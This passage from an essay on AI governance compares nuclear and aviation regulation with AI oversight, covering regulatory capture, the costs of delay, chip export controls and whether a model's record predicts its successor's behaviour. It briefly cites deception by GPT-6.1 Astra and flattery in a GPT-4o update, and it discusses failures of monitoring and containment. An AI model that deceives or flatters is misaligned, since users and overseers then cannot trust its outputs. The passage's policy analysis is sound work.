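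Regulatory capture can also happen slowly, as it did when the FAA let Boeing's employees approve much of the 737 MAX. Amodei would use either a government agency or licensed private evaluators. If developers could choose and pay those evaluators, lenient ones would win more business. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. The dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 is a reason to write those safeguards into law before the regulator has any power.

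Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. If AI eventually halved that number, each month of delay would mean about 25,000 more deaths in the United States alone.

That is a serious loss, and the history of nuclear power shows that caution can cause deaths that nobody counts. But delaying a model would not necessarily delay a cure by the same amount. Amodei notes that a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in trials and review. Shortening that process by a year would save more time than a 60-day wait would lose, and he recommends reforming it for this reason. A government could therefore be cautious about the most powerful models and still get many of their benefits sooner.

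### Borrowing from nuclear power and aviation

Researchers were drawing lessons for AI from nuclear history well before these proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the 2025 review, sorts their studies by the problem they address: the early development of a powerful technology, military strategy, international agreements, or domestic safety rules. It concludes that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ greatly. For example, the precedent of the Baruch Plan makes it easier to discuss radical ideas. The review cannot show whether the researchers' advice is right, because hardly any government has tried it on AI.

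The record of voluntary safety measures is more directly relevant, since AI companies still make most of their own rules. INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspectorate, could rely on each utility's fear of an accident at another, and on pressure from an insurer and a regulator. AI companies share some of that fear. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and he notes that a White House accord has since encouraged the industry to let in outside evaluators.

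Competition makes the comparison less favourable. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by telling another utility about a faulty valve. Anthropic withheld METR's best evidence because its rivals could have used it. Airlines compete too, but their staff still report near misses to NASA. AI developers could set up a similar reporting system for failures of monitoring or containment. It would be harder to run for research methods, where the same information is often both dangerous and commercially valuable.

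### Chips and fissile material

Control of nuclear weapons depends on the scarcity of uranium and plutonium, and many people hope that AI could be controlled in the same way through advanced chips. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and that export controls on chips delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
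|---|---|---|
| Who can produce it | Significant enrichment plants in 14 countries | A very small group of manufacturers, mainly in East Asia |
| Ordinary uses | Few for weapons-grade material | Many, in most large data centres |
| Amount needed | Roughly fixed for a given bomb design | Falls as training methods improve |
| Copying the result | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model |

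At the point of production, chips are a tighter chokepoint than enriched uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips themselves. A government could not secretly build a comparable industry inside a mountain, the way Iran built a centrifuge plant. A cluster of chips large enough to train a frontier model is also hard to hide, because it uses as much electricity as a town.

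Chips are much harder to control after they are made. Inspectors can treat highly enriched uranium as suspicious wherever they find it, but a chip that trains a dangerous model looks the same as one that recommends films. The number of chips needed can also fall as training methods improve. If a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to train today and better methods halve that number each year, 12,500 chips would be enough in three years, and a limit designed for the largest clusters would miss them.

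The biggest difference is that a finished AI model can be copied, unlike a stolen nuclear bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as they have chips for, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore understate the value of chips as a chokepoint for building new frontier models, but they are right that limiting chips cannot keep an ability scarce for long once several developers have it. They add that a single advance that made training much cheaper could undo the efforts of a government that relied mainly on scarcity.

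In practice, a chip chokepoint is useful for enforcing a temporary slowdown. Governments could monitor a few manufacturers and a modest number of very large data centres. This might make it possible to verify an agreement between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, at least for the biggest training runs. Older models would continue to spread.

### Downer's test

Downer's account of aviation raises the question of whether AI designs stay stable enough for one model's record to predict how its successor will perform. AI developers are conservative in one respect, since nearly all large language models use versions of the transformer, a basic design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Aircraft manufacturers have similarly kept to one basic airframe.

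But a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training, and developers cannot yet tell which changes in training are minor. The previous versions' records did not predict the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update or the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. An aircraft engineer can at least identify the parts that have changed, whereas training can alter billions of numbers in a model at once.

No frontier model passes the test, which is unsurprising while developers are competing to change their models as fast as possible. The simple, decades-old statistical tools that Narayanan and Kapoor found in courts and insurance come closest, because their designs are stable and researchers can study their errors.

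A developer could also freeze one version of a modern model and keep it on sale for years. Its record would help predict how that version would behave in familiar tasks. Hospitals and power companies could then wait until a model had a good record in less dangerous work, as airlines waited for air forces to try fly-by-wire controls. For a new frontier model with no such record, developers would instead have to follow the advice of Morone and Woodhouse and contain it before experimenting.

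The faster AI improves, the further a frozen version falls behind. If METR's estimate is right, an Anthropic model that has been in service for a year would trail the company's newest by an amount of improvement that used to take two years. A cautious hospital might accept that gap, but a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest models might not be able to.
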